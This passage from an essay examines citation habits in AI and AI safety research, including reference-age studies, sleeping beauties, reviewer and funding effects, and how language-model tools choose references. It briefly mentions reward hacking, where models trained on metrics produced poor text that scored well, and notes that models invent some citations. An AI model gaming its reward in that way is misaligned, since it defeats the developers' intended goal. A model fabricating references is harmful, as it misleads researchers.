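Age alone would make the AI safety paper 64 times as likely as the control paper to get the next citation. If readers respond only to in-field citations, popularity multiplies that advantage by 50, to a factor of 3,200. If they respond to all citations, popularity favours the control paper by a factor of 40, which reduces the AI safety paper's advantage to a factor of 1.6.

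The assumed five-year half-life may be much too short. Price estimated from older data that the average use of a cited paper falls by half in about 23 years and to a tenth in about a century. This is not quite the same quantity as the ageing term, but it shows roughly how much the assumption matters. A half-life of 30 years also gives a fall to about a tenth in a century. With that half-life, the control paper would be 20 times as likely as the AI safety paper to get the next citation if readers responded to its total citation count. If they responded to its in-field citation count, it would still be only a hundredth as likely.

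Recency bias and popularity bias often work against each other, because popularity protects famous old papers that recency bias would otherwise hurt. The Kalman filter, for example, should benefit from its popularity. Popularity bias can explain why AI safety researchers neglect an older work only if the work is obscure everywhere, or if they don't know that it is famous elsewhere.

Whether a control theory classic's fame reaches AI safety researchers depends on how they find papers. Search engines commonly show a paper's total citations, which would help a classic once it appeared in the results. Copying citations from other papers favors works already cited within the field, because researchers mostly read papers from their own field. Conversations with colleagues probably have the same effect. A researcher who relies on colleagues and recent reference lists could therefore miss a control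 paper with thousands of citations. In that case, the separation between the fields would be the original cause, and popularity would reinforce it.

### Sleeping beauties

Some papers attract almost no attention for decades and then suddenly become popular. Researchers who study citations call them sleeping beauties. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched for them among 22 million papers from the natural and social sciences.

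They gave each paper a "beauty coefficient". They draw a straight line on a graph from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year in between, they subtract the actual number of citations from the line's value, then divide the result by the actual number (or by 1 if there were none). Then they add up the results. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. A paper that gets no citations for ten years and then ten in the next year scores 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. The highest score in the data was 11,600, for a 1906 chemistry paper on adsorption that took off in 2002.

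The scores formed a continuous range, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so delayed recognition is a matter of degree. Cumulative advantage does not explain the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues simulated physics citations with a rule like Price's, the scores covered a much smaller range than the real ones. The 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen was among the top 15. Its citations did not take off until 1994, so having famous authors was evidently not enough to bring it early attention.

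Long-overlooked papers are often rediscovered by researchers in other fields. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a method for summarising data with many variables, rose sharply in 2002. A 1977 paper by Zachary in an anthropology journal described a small social network and went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until Girvan and Newman used the network to test a method for finding communities in graphs. The network then became a standard example in network science.

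These cases show that researchers in a field can go decades without citing a result they later find useful, and that a single influential paper can introduce it to them. But the earlier lack of citations was not necessarily neglect. Wang, Song and Barabási mention old papers on superconductivity that gained citations after physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s. Before then, researchers may have had little reason to cite them. Likewise, an old control theorem could have been of no use to AI safety researchers until they had systems it applied to.

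Nobody can count the useful papers that are never recognised. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that the chance of delayed recognition falls rapidly the longer a paper goes with hardly any citations. Recognition may also be slight when it comes. Eugene Garfield, a pioneer of citation indexing, wrote about delayed recognition in 1980. *Forsaking your own* (2025) reports that his article went largely unrecognised until about 2006, two years after another researcher had popularised the subject under the name "sleeping beauties", and that it gained only a modest number of citations even then.

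## How old the references in AI papers are, and what changes their age

Citation models describe how a paper's chance of new citations fades with age, while other studies measure how old the works in a field's reference lists are. Most of these studies of AI cover natural language processing (NLP), the branch that deals with human language. They consistently find that AI papers cite more recent work than they did ten years ago. It is much harder to say how much of this change is recency bias, because a fast-growing field would cite newer work even if its authors had no preference for it.

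### Mean and median age

The citation age of a reference is the year of the citing paper minus the year of the cited work. Researchers summarize a reference list by its mean or median age, and the two can differ widely. For example, a 2025 paper might have five references, four of them recent and one to Kalman's 1960 paper on his filter. In the second row of the table, a 2020 paper replaces Kalman's.

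| Years of the works cited | Ages | Mean age | Median age | Share over ten years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, 2023, 2022, 2021, 1960 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 65 | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| 2024, 2023, 2022, 2021, 2020 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 | 0% |

The single old reference raises the mean from 3 to 15 but leaves the median at 3. If every paper in a field cited one famous classic and otherwise only new work, a reader could wrongly infer from the mean that researchers there read many old papers, or from the median that they read none. Some studies also report the share of references above a certain age, usually ten years.

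All three measures would stay the same if an author replaced a citation to Kalman's paper with one to a forgotten theorem from the same year. They can therefore show that a field rarely cites old work, but not whether it cites the right old work.

### Language research and its neighbours

In *On Forgetting to Cite Older Papers*, Bollmann and Elliott (2020) examined NLP papers published from 2010 to 2019 at selected venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Later papers tended to cite more recent work, but the rate at which they cited papers more than 15 years old stayed fairly stable. Both can be true if newer references mainly replace references to papers of intermediate age. The stable rate is more relevant here because the control theory that critics have in mind is mostly much older than 15 years.

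*Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) covered about 71,500 NLP papers. Around 62% of the works they cited had appeared in the previous five years, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. The median age of cited works rose steadily from 1990 to 2014 and then began to fall. The most-cited papers of the last decade had the narrowest range of ages in their own reference lists, which was not true in the 1990s. Singh and colleagues thought these papers had probably encouraged others to concentrate on recent work. Copying references would have that effect, but so would a new method that made older ones less useful, since the papers that introduced it would have few older works to cite.

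In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) compared the age of references in NLP and other fields. From OpenAlex, a database of about 240 million papers, they sampled 1% of the papers in each of 20 fields, or at least 30,000 papers, covering 1980 to 2023. They then averaged the papers' mean citation ages. NLP had the youngest references, with a mean age of 9.4 years, but medicine (9.5), engineering (9.5) and machine learning (9.6) were very close. Computer science as a whole averaged 10.1 years, mathematics 11.5 and history 14.9.

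They also tracked the share of references more than ten years old. In NLP, this share rose from 1990 to 2015 and then fell by 12.8% from its peak. In machine learning, it fell by 5.5%. The average share across the 20 fields peaked in 2019 and then fell by 2.2%, so AI changed in the same direction as most subjects, but earlier and further.

The age of a reference also depends on its subject. The mathematics and linguistics work that NLP papers cited was about 13 years old on average, while the engineering work was only 4.1 years old. The engineering figure is the most relevant of these to the claim about control theory, and it fits the claim, since it suggests that language researchers rarely look at old engineering papers. But engineering includes much besides control, and the database may classify a theorem about feedback as mathematics.

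Wahle and colleagues define citation amnesia as the tendency not to cite enough good, relevant work from the past. They acknowledge that only experts can judge which old works were good and relevant, and that their study instead measured the age of the cited works.

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, objected to singling out language research. They collected the references of about 300,000 papers in 15 fields, all posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2013 and 2022. The table gives their results for nine of those fields.

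| Field | Mean age, 2013 | Mean age, 2022 | Median age, 2013 | Median age, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | 10.9 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 | 7 | 4 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 | 7 | 4 |
| General AI | 17.6 | 7.2 | 18 | 4 |
| Cryptography and security | 9.7 | 7.6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Information theory | 9.7 | 10.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 | 9 | 9.5 |
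| Particle physics (theory and experiment) | 10.3 | 13.7 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Differential equations | 14.9 | 17.2 | 10 | 12 |

References got much younger in all four AI fields. In the rest of computer science their age changed little on average, and in several other sciences they got older. Nguyen and Eger point out that one would expect ages to rise in a settled field, because every year adds to the stock of old papers that authors can cite. The fall in general AI is less dramatic than it looks, since the mean age dropped from 17.6 to 12.2 years between 2013 and 2014, and the 2013 figure may be a fluke. By 2020 the decline had almost stopped in all four AI fields.

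By 2022, the mean reference ages that Nguyen and Eger found for NLP and machine learning were well below Wahle and colleagues' averages, and they found a much steeper fall in NLP. The two groups studied different papers. Nguyen and Eger used preprints, which probably come from the faster-moving part of a field, while Wahle and colleagues' figure of 9.4 years for NLP is an average over a much longer period. Both groups found a larger change in NLP than in machine learning, but Nguyen and Eger are right that references became newer across AI. A critic of AI safety research could take that as support, because most neighbouring fields now cite newer work, although none of the 15 fields studied is control engineering, formal verification or AI safety itself.

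### What growth does to reference lists

Suppose the total number of papers in a field doubles every T years, and authors pick their references at random from everything the field has published. Half of the papers are then less than T years old, so the median citation age is T. The mean is T divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 1.44 times T. The share of references more than ten years old is 2^(−10/T).

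| Time the field takes to double | Median age | Mean age | Share over ten years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 15 | 21.6 | 63% |
| 10 years | 10 | 14.4 | 50% |
| 5 years | 5 | 7.2 | 25% |
| 2 years | 2 | 2.9 | 3% |

If the number of papers in the field starts doubling every two years instead of every ten, the field's references will get much younger, even though nobody in this example prefers new work.

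As the field grows, old papers' share of references falls even if people cite them as often as before. Say the field has 1,000 papers, and next year's 400 new papers each cite 30 of them. That makes 12,000 references, or 12 for each existing paper. Years later the field has 10,000 papers, and 4,000 new ones in a year make 120,000 references, again 12 for each existing paper. The original 1,000 papers receive as many citations a year as before, but their share of all references has fallen from 100% to 10%.

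AI has grown at about the rates in the bottom rows of the table. In Nguyen and Eger's data, the number of NLP papers on the preprint server rose from 219 in 2013 to 7,133 in 2022, doubling about every 1.8 years. Some of that growth may only reflect a new habit of posting preprints. Submissions to the field's main conference rose more slowly, from 664 to 3,378, doubling about every 3.8 years. If the field had always grown at one of those rates and authors chose their references at random, the median age of those references would be between 1.8 and 3.8 years. The actual median in 2022 was 3 years.

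Growth alone could therefore produce reference lists about as young as the real ones. But the calculation is crude. NLP grew more slowly before 2013, and its authors also cite slower-growing fields. Both facts should make references older than the calculation suggests, so some preference for new work may also be keeping the real lists young.

Wahle and colleagues tried to allow for growth. They divided a field's mean citation age in each year by the logarithm of V, the number of papers it published that year (plus 1, so that the logarithm is never taken of zero):

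adjusted age = mean age / log(V + 1)

They report that the adjusted age in NLP fell by 10.4%, compared with 12.8% without the adjustment, and that the general trend across fields also remained. They conclude that growth does not directly drive the trend.

The formula cannot support that conclusion, because it corrects in the wrong direction. If growth makes references younger, a correction should raise the later ages, but dividing by a number that increases with V lowers them further. For example, if a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 and its mean citation age stays at exactly ten years, its adjusted age falls by 25%. Growth can only make the adjusted decline larger than the original one, yet the adjusted decline reported for NLP is smaller, possibly because Wahle and colleagues use 12.8% for both the fall in the share of old references and the fall in mean age.

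Their second argument was that citation age is only weakly correlated with the number of papers in NLP (0.19) and computer science (0.28). But in the random example, the age of references depends on how fast the field grows, not its size. A field that has always doubled every five years has a median citation age of five years whether it publishes 1,000 papers a year or 100,000, so a weak correlation with size is no evidence against the growth explanation.

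Wahle and colleagues' data give a better reason to think that growth alone does not explain the decline in older references. In the humanities, which have not expanded as AI has, the share of references more than ten years old also dropped sharply after about 2015. The researchers suggest several possible causes, which they did not test, including reviewers who favour recent papers, pressure to publish more and smaller papers, and preprint servers that make new work available immediately.

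For future work, Nguyen and Eger propose a sounder approach: building a statistical model of how old a paper's references should be and counting only the difference from that as bias. Even this difference would need interpreting, because newer work is sometimes better. Their example is software that scores machine translations and summaries, where methods from the early 2000s dominated until much better ones replaced them in the late 2010s. Researchers who then stopped citing the old methods were not showing a bias. Singh and colleagues also mention that a technology that transforms a field can shift its citations towards very new work.

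The age studies show that AI researchers' references got younger, but not that recency bias is the reason. Growth in the number of papers still makes researchers less likely to read an old control theorem, because they have limited time and many more new papers to choose from than in 2013.

### Reviewers and funders

If reviewers reward recent references, authors have a reason to leave old ones out. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such a preference in 28,358 submissions from 2017 to 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public. They had novelty ratings for 6,473 papers from 2022 and 2023, when reviewers scored technical novelty (new ideas or methods) separately from empirical novelty (new experimental results).

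For each paper, Jung and colleagues calculated the average age of the references, the share from the last two years and the share more than five years old. Papers with younger references got higher ratings for empirical novelty, but ratings for technical novelty were almost unrelated to the age of the references.

Reviewers may prefer recent references, but this result has other possible explanations. Someone who works on a new topic will have mostly new papers to cite, and her results are also more likely to be the first of their kind. A good experiment deserves a better rating, and it also brings in recent references because it compares a method with the best current alternatives. Jung and colleagues say that their results are correlational, but they still advise authors with borderline papers to emphasise novelty with recent references. Authors who follow this advice will make their reference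 lists younger whether or not reviewers prefer recent work.

The study is weak evidence that reviewers discourage authors from citing old theory. An AI paper would most likely use an idea from control theory in its method, where technical novelty is at stake, and the age of references made no difference there. The measures also treat a 2015 paper and a 1965 theorem alike, since both are more than five years old. Adding one old reference to a list of 50 barely changes the share of old references, and authors can satisfy a reviewer who wants newer work by adding some without removing older references.

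Funding may also affect the age of references. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, Gnewuch, Ruas and their colleagues (2025) studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They identified funders from acknowledgements extracted by the Scopus database, and sorted 78,333 names into companies and others, partly by hand and partly with name-matching software. Papers with industry funding cited more recent work and fewer old papers than papers with no funding.

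Again, this is an association. NLP and computer vision, the two fields with the youngest references in Nguyen and Eger's data, together accounted for 58% of the industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022. Industry funding also became much more common as AI references got younger, rising from 4% of papers in 2016 to 11% in 2020. Any comparison that mixed subjects or years would therefore find younger references in industry-funded papers even if the funding had no influence on what authors cited. The funding records are also incomplete, because a paper by company employees that thanks no funder could count as unfunded.

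Even if industry funding does make references younger, the direct effect would be too small to explain much of the fall in their age. About 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022 had industry funding. If that funding made their references two years younger, the average for all papers would fall by only 0.2 years. The mean age of references in NLP papers fell by almost five years between 2013 and 2022. Companies might still have a larger indirect influence by producing papers that other researchers then cite.

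### What AI writing and search tools cite

Tools have changed citation habits before. Wahle and colleagues report that Verstak and others found a 39% rise between 1990 and 2013 in computer scientists' citing of papers more than ten years old, and attributed it to easier online access to the literature. Researchers now also use language models to draft text and suggest references, and these models favor some references over others.

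In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the references chosen by language models with those chosen by human authors. They took 1,746 papers from three NLP conferences in 2025 and removed the sentences that contained citations, one at a time. They gave a model the sentences before and after the gap, the paper's title, venue and year, the section heading and the number of works cited in the missing sentence. The model then had to write a replacement sentence and name that many real papers. Six models did this for almost 64,000 gaps. The papers all came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

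For the same kind of citation, the models generally chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose. The gap was widest when the citation supported a claim. It was much smaller when the citation drew a contrast with other work, where two of the models chose less-cited papers than the human authors did.

The models also chose older papers than human authors did, especially for contrasts, where the models' choices were 1.6 to 3.3 years older. But human authors' choices for contrasts were only about two years old on average, so the models' choices were still only about four to six years old, much newer than the control theory of the 1960s.

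Part of the difference in age must come from the models' training, since a model without a search tool cannot cite a paper that was not in its training data. To test whether this explained the whole difference, Liu and colleagues looked only at cited works from before 2024, which all the models could have been trained on. The age gap was still 0.4 to 1.0 years larger for contrasts than for other citations, which suggests that missing recent papers is only part of the explanation.

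The models' tendency to suggest older work helps an obscure old result slightly, if at all, and their tendency to suggest popular work hurts it. They might suggest the Kalman filter, but probably not a little-known theorem from the same decade. If authors accept the models' suggestions, the citation gap between famous and obscure work will widen.

The exact numbers are uncertain, partly because Liu and colleagues could match only 40% to 82% of the models' references to a real record, compared with 87% of the human ones, and left the rest out. They checked 100 of GPT-5.1's unmatched titles and found that 28 were invented and 51 were real works with garbled titles. If models garble obscure titles more often, the comparison left out some of their attempts to cite obscure work, and the results exaggerate their bias toward popular papers. The six models are also no longer current. Liu and colleagues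 gave GPT-5.1 live web search in one test, but they reported only how it affected the tone of the citations, not their age or popularity.

A language model, however, doesn't share an author's circle of colleagues, so it could in principle lead her to a field that none of them reads. Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of the cases that Liu and colleagues could trace, while the models cited those people in at most 1.6%. The models' choices were also slightly further away in the network of scientists who have written papers together. But Liu and colleagues could trace only about a quarter of the human citations, and scientists who are further away in this network may still work in the same field.

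A researcher who does hear of an old theorem might ask an AI tool for the reference. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested how well this works. They gave three models with web search the titles and authors of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, asked for a full bibliographic entry for each, and checked details such as the year, journal and page numbers.

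The models got 92.7% of the details right for popular papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Only about half of the entries had no errors. The models used their search tools for 97% of the requests, so a failure to search does not explain the lower scores for little-cited and recent papers. Rao and Callison-Burch concluded that the models still relied heavily on memory.

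Judging by the score for little-cited papers, which is the best guide here, the models would probably make more mistakes with an obscure old result than with a famous one. The low score for recent papers does not apply, because an old result appeared long before the models' training ended. But the test included no papers from before 2010, so nobody knows how well the models would do on a theorem from 1965. The test also begins after the researcher has chosen what to cite, so it does not measure whether a tool would have suggested the result. A wrong entry still does some harm, because readers may fail to find the work and other authors may copy the mistake, as they copied the misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury studied.

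When Rao and Callison-Burch had the models revise their entries against records from a bibliographic database, the share of entries with no errors rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Such revision helps only if the database has a good record of the work, which may be less likely for an old technical report than for a recent journal article.

A search tool doesn't have to favour popular or recent papers. In *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals*, Basseri, Protopapas and colleagues (2026) built one that ranks papers by their text. They took 14,735 sentences from review papers, mostly in astrophysics, and removed the citations. For each sentence, the software searched 52,618 papers for passages with a similar meaning. The best version found at least one of the works cited in the original sentence in its top 25 results for 81% of the sentences.

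Basseri and colleagues then tried mixing in a second ranking, by either recency or citation count. Across a range of weights, both additions generally made the software worse at finding the works that the reviewers had cited. Among papers with similar content, the reviewers evidently had no strong preference for new or popular ones. Basseri and colleagues suggest that this is because people writing review papers try to cite the foundational and most fitting work. People writing ordinary papers may behave differently.

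This study is the most encouraging of the three for an obscure old result. A tool that ranks papers by content alone ignores a theorem's age and citation count, and in this test it found more of the works that experts had chosen. But the theorem must be in the collection, and the software must be able to link it to the researcher's sentence. Basseri and colleagues matched astrophysicists' sentences with papers from their own area, where authors share a vocabulary. If an AI safety researcher described her problem in her own field's terms, the software would have to match it with a theorem that control engineers stated in quite different terms.

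## What AI safety papers cite

The studies of citation age cover AI as a whole or its largest branches. One way to test whether AI safety researchers overlook control theory and formal verification is to count the references to those fields in a large sample of AI safety papers. Several recent studies look at what AI safety researchers write about, whom they write with, or what a neighbouring group of researchers cites. None of them includes this count, so their evidence is indirect.

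Counting how often AI safety papers cite control theory would be hard, because someone would have to decide which papers are AI safety research and which of the works they cite are control theory. Titles are a poor guide, since "control" often means oversight, and "policy" can mean a government's plan or, in both control theory and machine learning, a rule for choosing actions. Sorting cited works by journal would avoid some of these mistakes but miss any control theory published at machine-learning conferences. The result would also need a standard of comparison. If 1% of references went to control theory, that might be far too few or enough, depending on how useful control theory is for the problems those papers address.

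### Two fields that rarely cite each other

In the closest case, *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) measured how often two groups of researchers who work on nearly the same problem cite each other. One group builds reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training so that the model learns to produce higher-scoring ones. The other builds evaluation metrics, which score outputs to find out how good a model is. Both reward models and metrics take in a text and return a number that should agree with human judgement.

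Research on reward models overlaps with AI safety research because developers use reward models to train language models on human preferences, including the preference that they refuse harmful requests. Researchers in both fields have also run into the same difficulties. When researchers trained earlier text generators to maximise word-overlap metrics, the generators produced clumsy text that scored well. AI safety researchers call this reward hacking, and it remains a major problem for reward models.

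Gehrmann searched the database Semantic Scholar and selected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025. These papers contained about 10,000 references per field per year. Gehrmann sorted the cited works by words in their titles or abstracts, using "metric" or "metrics" to identify works on evaluation metrics and "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy" to identify works on reward models. Gehrmann also studied the newer practice of using a language model to judge other models' outputs, but found only 76 papers on it from the last three years.

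Fewer than 10% of the references went from one field to another. Almost 40% of the references in reward-model papers stayed within that field, compared with only 15% to 20% for metric papers. Gehrmann attributes the lower figure to the variety of metric papers, since a paper on metrics for summaries also cites work on summarisation. Reward-model papers mostly cited work from machine-learning conferences and journals, while metric papers drew on a wider mix. The trends were similar when Gehrmann used only the top 100 or 200 papers for each year.

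Gehrmann warns that the exact figures depend on the signal words. A paper about metrics would not count if its title and abstract never used the word, and a paper about robots that learn a "policy" would count as work on reward models. It is also unclear what share of references *should* be to work in the other field. A reward-model paper with 50 references would cite four works on metrics if 8% of its references were to that field, and four might be enough.

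"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (Stiennon et al., 2020), an influential paper, compared its human ratings with ROUGE, an old word-overlap metric, but not with the better metrics that already existed. Authors copy many of their references from earlier papers, so an omission in a paper that everyone starts from could easily spread through a field.

Reward-model papers also cite very recent work. In papers from 2025, the average reference was 3.6 years old, compared with 3.8 years in papers on language models as judges and 5.0 years in papers on metrics. All three averages are below the 6.2 years that Nguyen and Eger found for language research in 2022. About 62% of the references in reward-model papers were less than two years old, compared with 47% in metric papers. Gehrmann calls this recency bias, but the number of reward-model papers has grown exponentially, and such growth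 makes references younger even without bias.

### Testing the overlooked work

Researchers in two fields can ignore each other's work without losing anything if neither group has much to learn from the other. Gehrmann anticipated this objection and tested whether reward-model researchers had missed something useful.

The first test used a benchmark for reward models in which the model must pick which of two translations of the same text human evaluators rated higher. The benchmark's creators had found that models that did well on easy pairs often did poorly on hard ones, and concluded that the hard pairs required more sophisticated methods. But they had not tried any metric designed for translation. Gehrmann ran one, CometKiwi from 2022, on the hard pairs and compared it with the two best models from the original test. CometKiwi has 550 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural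 network. Aya Expanse, one of those two models, has 32 billion, about 58 times as many.

| Direction of translation | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |
| Average of the four | 68.0% | 72.3% | 71.5% |

The old metric was the best of the three at judging translations into Chinese and nearly the best at judging those into German. It was the worst at judging translations into English, where it scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On average it did slightly worse than the large models. Reward-model researchers had therefore overlooked a much smaller tool that was better for some purposes, though not all.

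In the second test, language models judged whether a summary was faithful to the article it summarised. Gehrmann used 7,793 examples with human ratings. A dedicated model's scores correlated at 0.59 with the human ratings, while none of the general-purpose language models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got above 0.50. The dedicated model had an advantage because its developers had trained it on the same kind of data. Other researchers have found the opposite in similar comparisons, and Gehrmann concludes only that it is unclear whether the general models have caught up.

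Tests like these are better evidence of neglect than citation counts, which show at most that researchers do not cite a piece of work. Neglect requires that the work bears on a current problem and that using it would have improved the results, and a test can show both. Critics of AI safety research could test control theory the same way, by applying a particular theorem to a current problem and comparing the outcome with that of the best existing method. But Gehrmann chose the two tasks to show that closer collaboration could have helped, so they establish that missed opportunities exist but not how common they are.

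They also do not show that attention bias was the cause. A three-year-old paper is recent compared with the control theory that critics of AI safety research mention, much of which dates from the 1960s. CometKiwi was younger than the average work cited in reward-model papers, although it was older than most of the works they cited. A preference for new work might explain part of the oversight, but the separation between the fields probably explains more, because the two groups use different words for the same things and run separate benchmarks.

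Reuse should also be easy in this case, because both groups work with language models and a reward-model researcher can download a metric and run it in an afternoon. A theorem about feedback takes more work to reuse, since someone must first check its assumptions against the AI system. If useful work from such a close field can go unused, work from a more distant field certainly could too. But a result from a more distant field is also more likely not to fit the new problem at all.

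### Maps of AI safety research

Other studies map AI safety research. Each defines the field's boundary differently, which changes how prominent control theory and formal verification appear.

Control theory and formal verification are most visible when AI safety is defined broadly. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They searched two large databases for papers that combined terms for AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following references from 11 influential papers. They kept only papers whose stated motivation included a need for safe AI.

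Software then grouped terms that tended to occur together in titles and abstracts into four clusters. One was about safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without breaking certain limits. Papers in this cluster deal with stability, constraints and uncertain environments, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh write that this emphasis directly mirrors the principles of control theory. They also found that about 10% of the 383 papers presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, typically from the perspective of verification. Some used Lyapunov functions, a standard tool of control theory for proving that a system will settle. The algorithms in more applied papers often lacked rigorous guarantees.

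On this definition, at least part of AI safety research uses methods from both older fields. But the review maps topics rather than citations. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted to show that AI safety continues older engineering traditions, and they treat similar subject matter as a sign of continuity, though it could also come from independent rediscovery. A simple search for "control" would be misleading, because they list "lack of control enforcement" as a risk, and a leading example of work on it is training language models with human feedback.

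The review excluded papers whose contribution was specific to one narrow application, so it might have left out a proof that a certain aircraft controller is safe. That would understate the place of control theory and verification. But the search ended on November 1, 2023, and largely left out preprints and online forums, where much of the work on language models first appears. That probably makes the older fields look more prominent than they are in current research.

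A narrower definition of AI safety gives very different results. In 2026, a project used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. It classed 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety, using a definition centred on the most advanced AI and on systems with the wrong goals. It then divided these papers into 17 categories, the largest of which were interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks (657 papers), and alignment training (457). None of the 17 is control theory or formal verification. A category called "control" has nine papers, but its name and the categories listed near it suggest that it means the oversight of untrustworthy models.

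The missing categories may reflect the design of the scheme more than the content of the papers. Each paper could go into only one category, so a paper proving that no small change to an image can fool a neural network would probably count as "adversarial robustness". The scheme put work on the reliability of ordinary AI systems in a separate class outside AI safety, which may have included some verification papers. The project also did not cover control theorists' own conferences.

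The project counted nine AI safety papers at these conferences in 2019 and 744 in 2025, so the number doubled about every 11 months. If authors picked their references at random from a literature growing at that rate, half of the references would be less than a year old. Authors also cite older and slower-growing fields, but AI safety papers should still have many recent references even if authors have no bias toward recent work.

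A third map shows who works with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. It comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), a study of the divide between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller associate safety with existential risk and the control of powerful systems, and ethics with fairness, accountability and present harms. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed.

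Roytburg and Miller then looked at authors with at least two of these papers and reported that 83.1% of collaborations were within one of the two groups, far more than in networks with the same authors but randomly shuffled labels. However, this figure seems to leave out collaborations with authors who had worked on both subjects, and those authors were 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and that 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were with other ethics authors. If there were 100 collaborations between safety authors, these percentages would imply 36 between the groups and 77 between ethics authors. Then 177 of 213 collaborations would be within a group, which matches the reported 83.1% without counting any collaborations with authors who had worked on both subjects. The two communities are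 probably less separate than the 83.1% suggests.

The study is only distantly relevant to control theory. All 12 conferences are about machine learning, language, or the ethics and security of AI, so control theorists who publish only elsewhere would not appear in the data. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship rather than citations because they consider citations a noisy sign of intellectual influence. But researchers can use the work of people they have never written with, as most users of the Kalman filter do. The study does suggest that groups with related concerns can stay partly separate even at the same conferences, and researchers who attend different conferences have fewer chances to meet.

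### The references of one consensus document

A single reference list cannot replace a count, but it can show in detail how older work is cited or omitted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) updated the 2025 statement of research priorities after a meeting in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes. If AI safety researchers widely regarded control theory as important to their work, the document would be a natural place to mention it.

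The main report has a section called "Control". Like the 2025 edition, it begins with the engineering definition, which includes feedback, and then covers other topics, such as computer chips that can prove what software they are running, filters for harmful text, and the use of weaker AI models to oversee stronger ones. It appears to cite no control theory. Its oldest citation is a 2018 proposal to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

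Control theory may have little to offer on some of these topics. For example, there is no equation for whether a model's written reasoning is honest, as there is for the temperature of a heated room. Control theory is more likely to help with monitoring, because the passage on that topic recommends software that detects unusual behaviour in a running system. But the passage does not cite Basseville's 1988 survey of change detection, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cited, or any similar work.

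A short passage on formal verification cites two papers, both from 2024: *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by Dalrymple and colleagues, and one about turning what a neural network has learned into ordinary code. Casper and Mindermann repeat the 2025 view that proofs could cover AI-written code and containment measures, but not yet the behaviour of the most advanced models. The lack of older references is unlikely to come from ignorance, because the steering committee included Luke Ong, whose research covers program verification.

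The report's companion volume, on managing the risks of AI agents, describes AgentArmor, a ByteDance system that treats the record of an agent's actions as a computer program and formally analyses it for security problems. This is an example of verification under a newer name. Program analysis is a long-established part of computer science.

The section on system safety does mention the long history of safety engineering in aircraft and nuclear reactors, but through two recent works. It cites a 2019 book by Sidney Dekker on a century of research into accidents and a 2023 paper that applies safety engineering methods to machine learning. Readers can find the older literature through Dekker's book.

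The main report does quote one much older work, a 1994 paper by the AI researchers Weld and Etzioni. The introduction to the section on building trustworthy systems includes their warning that people would reject autonomous agents unless someone could make them safe. The quotation explains why the problem matters but does not supply a method. The only other entry from before 2016 among the 273 in the reference list is Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, listed as a 2018 reprint. (An entry dated 2014 is actually a preprint from December 2024.) Less than 1% of the list is therefore more than ten years old, compared with about 17% of the works cited in the language research that Singh and colleagues studied.

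A list of priorities is bound to cite newer work than an ordinary paper, because it is meant to tell funders and governments what to do next. This one also emphasises what had changed since 2025. Casper and Mindermann drew on other recent reports and lists of priorities, which would bring in recent references. A few lead writers chose most of the references, and a different team might have cited other works for the same statements. The references show which works the writers thought would support their points, not what the contributors have read or use in their own research.

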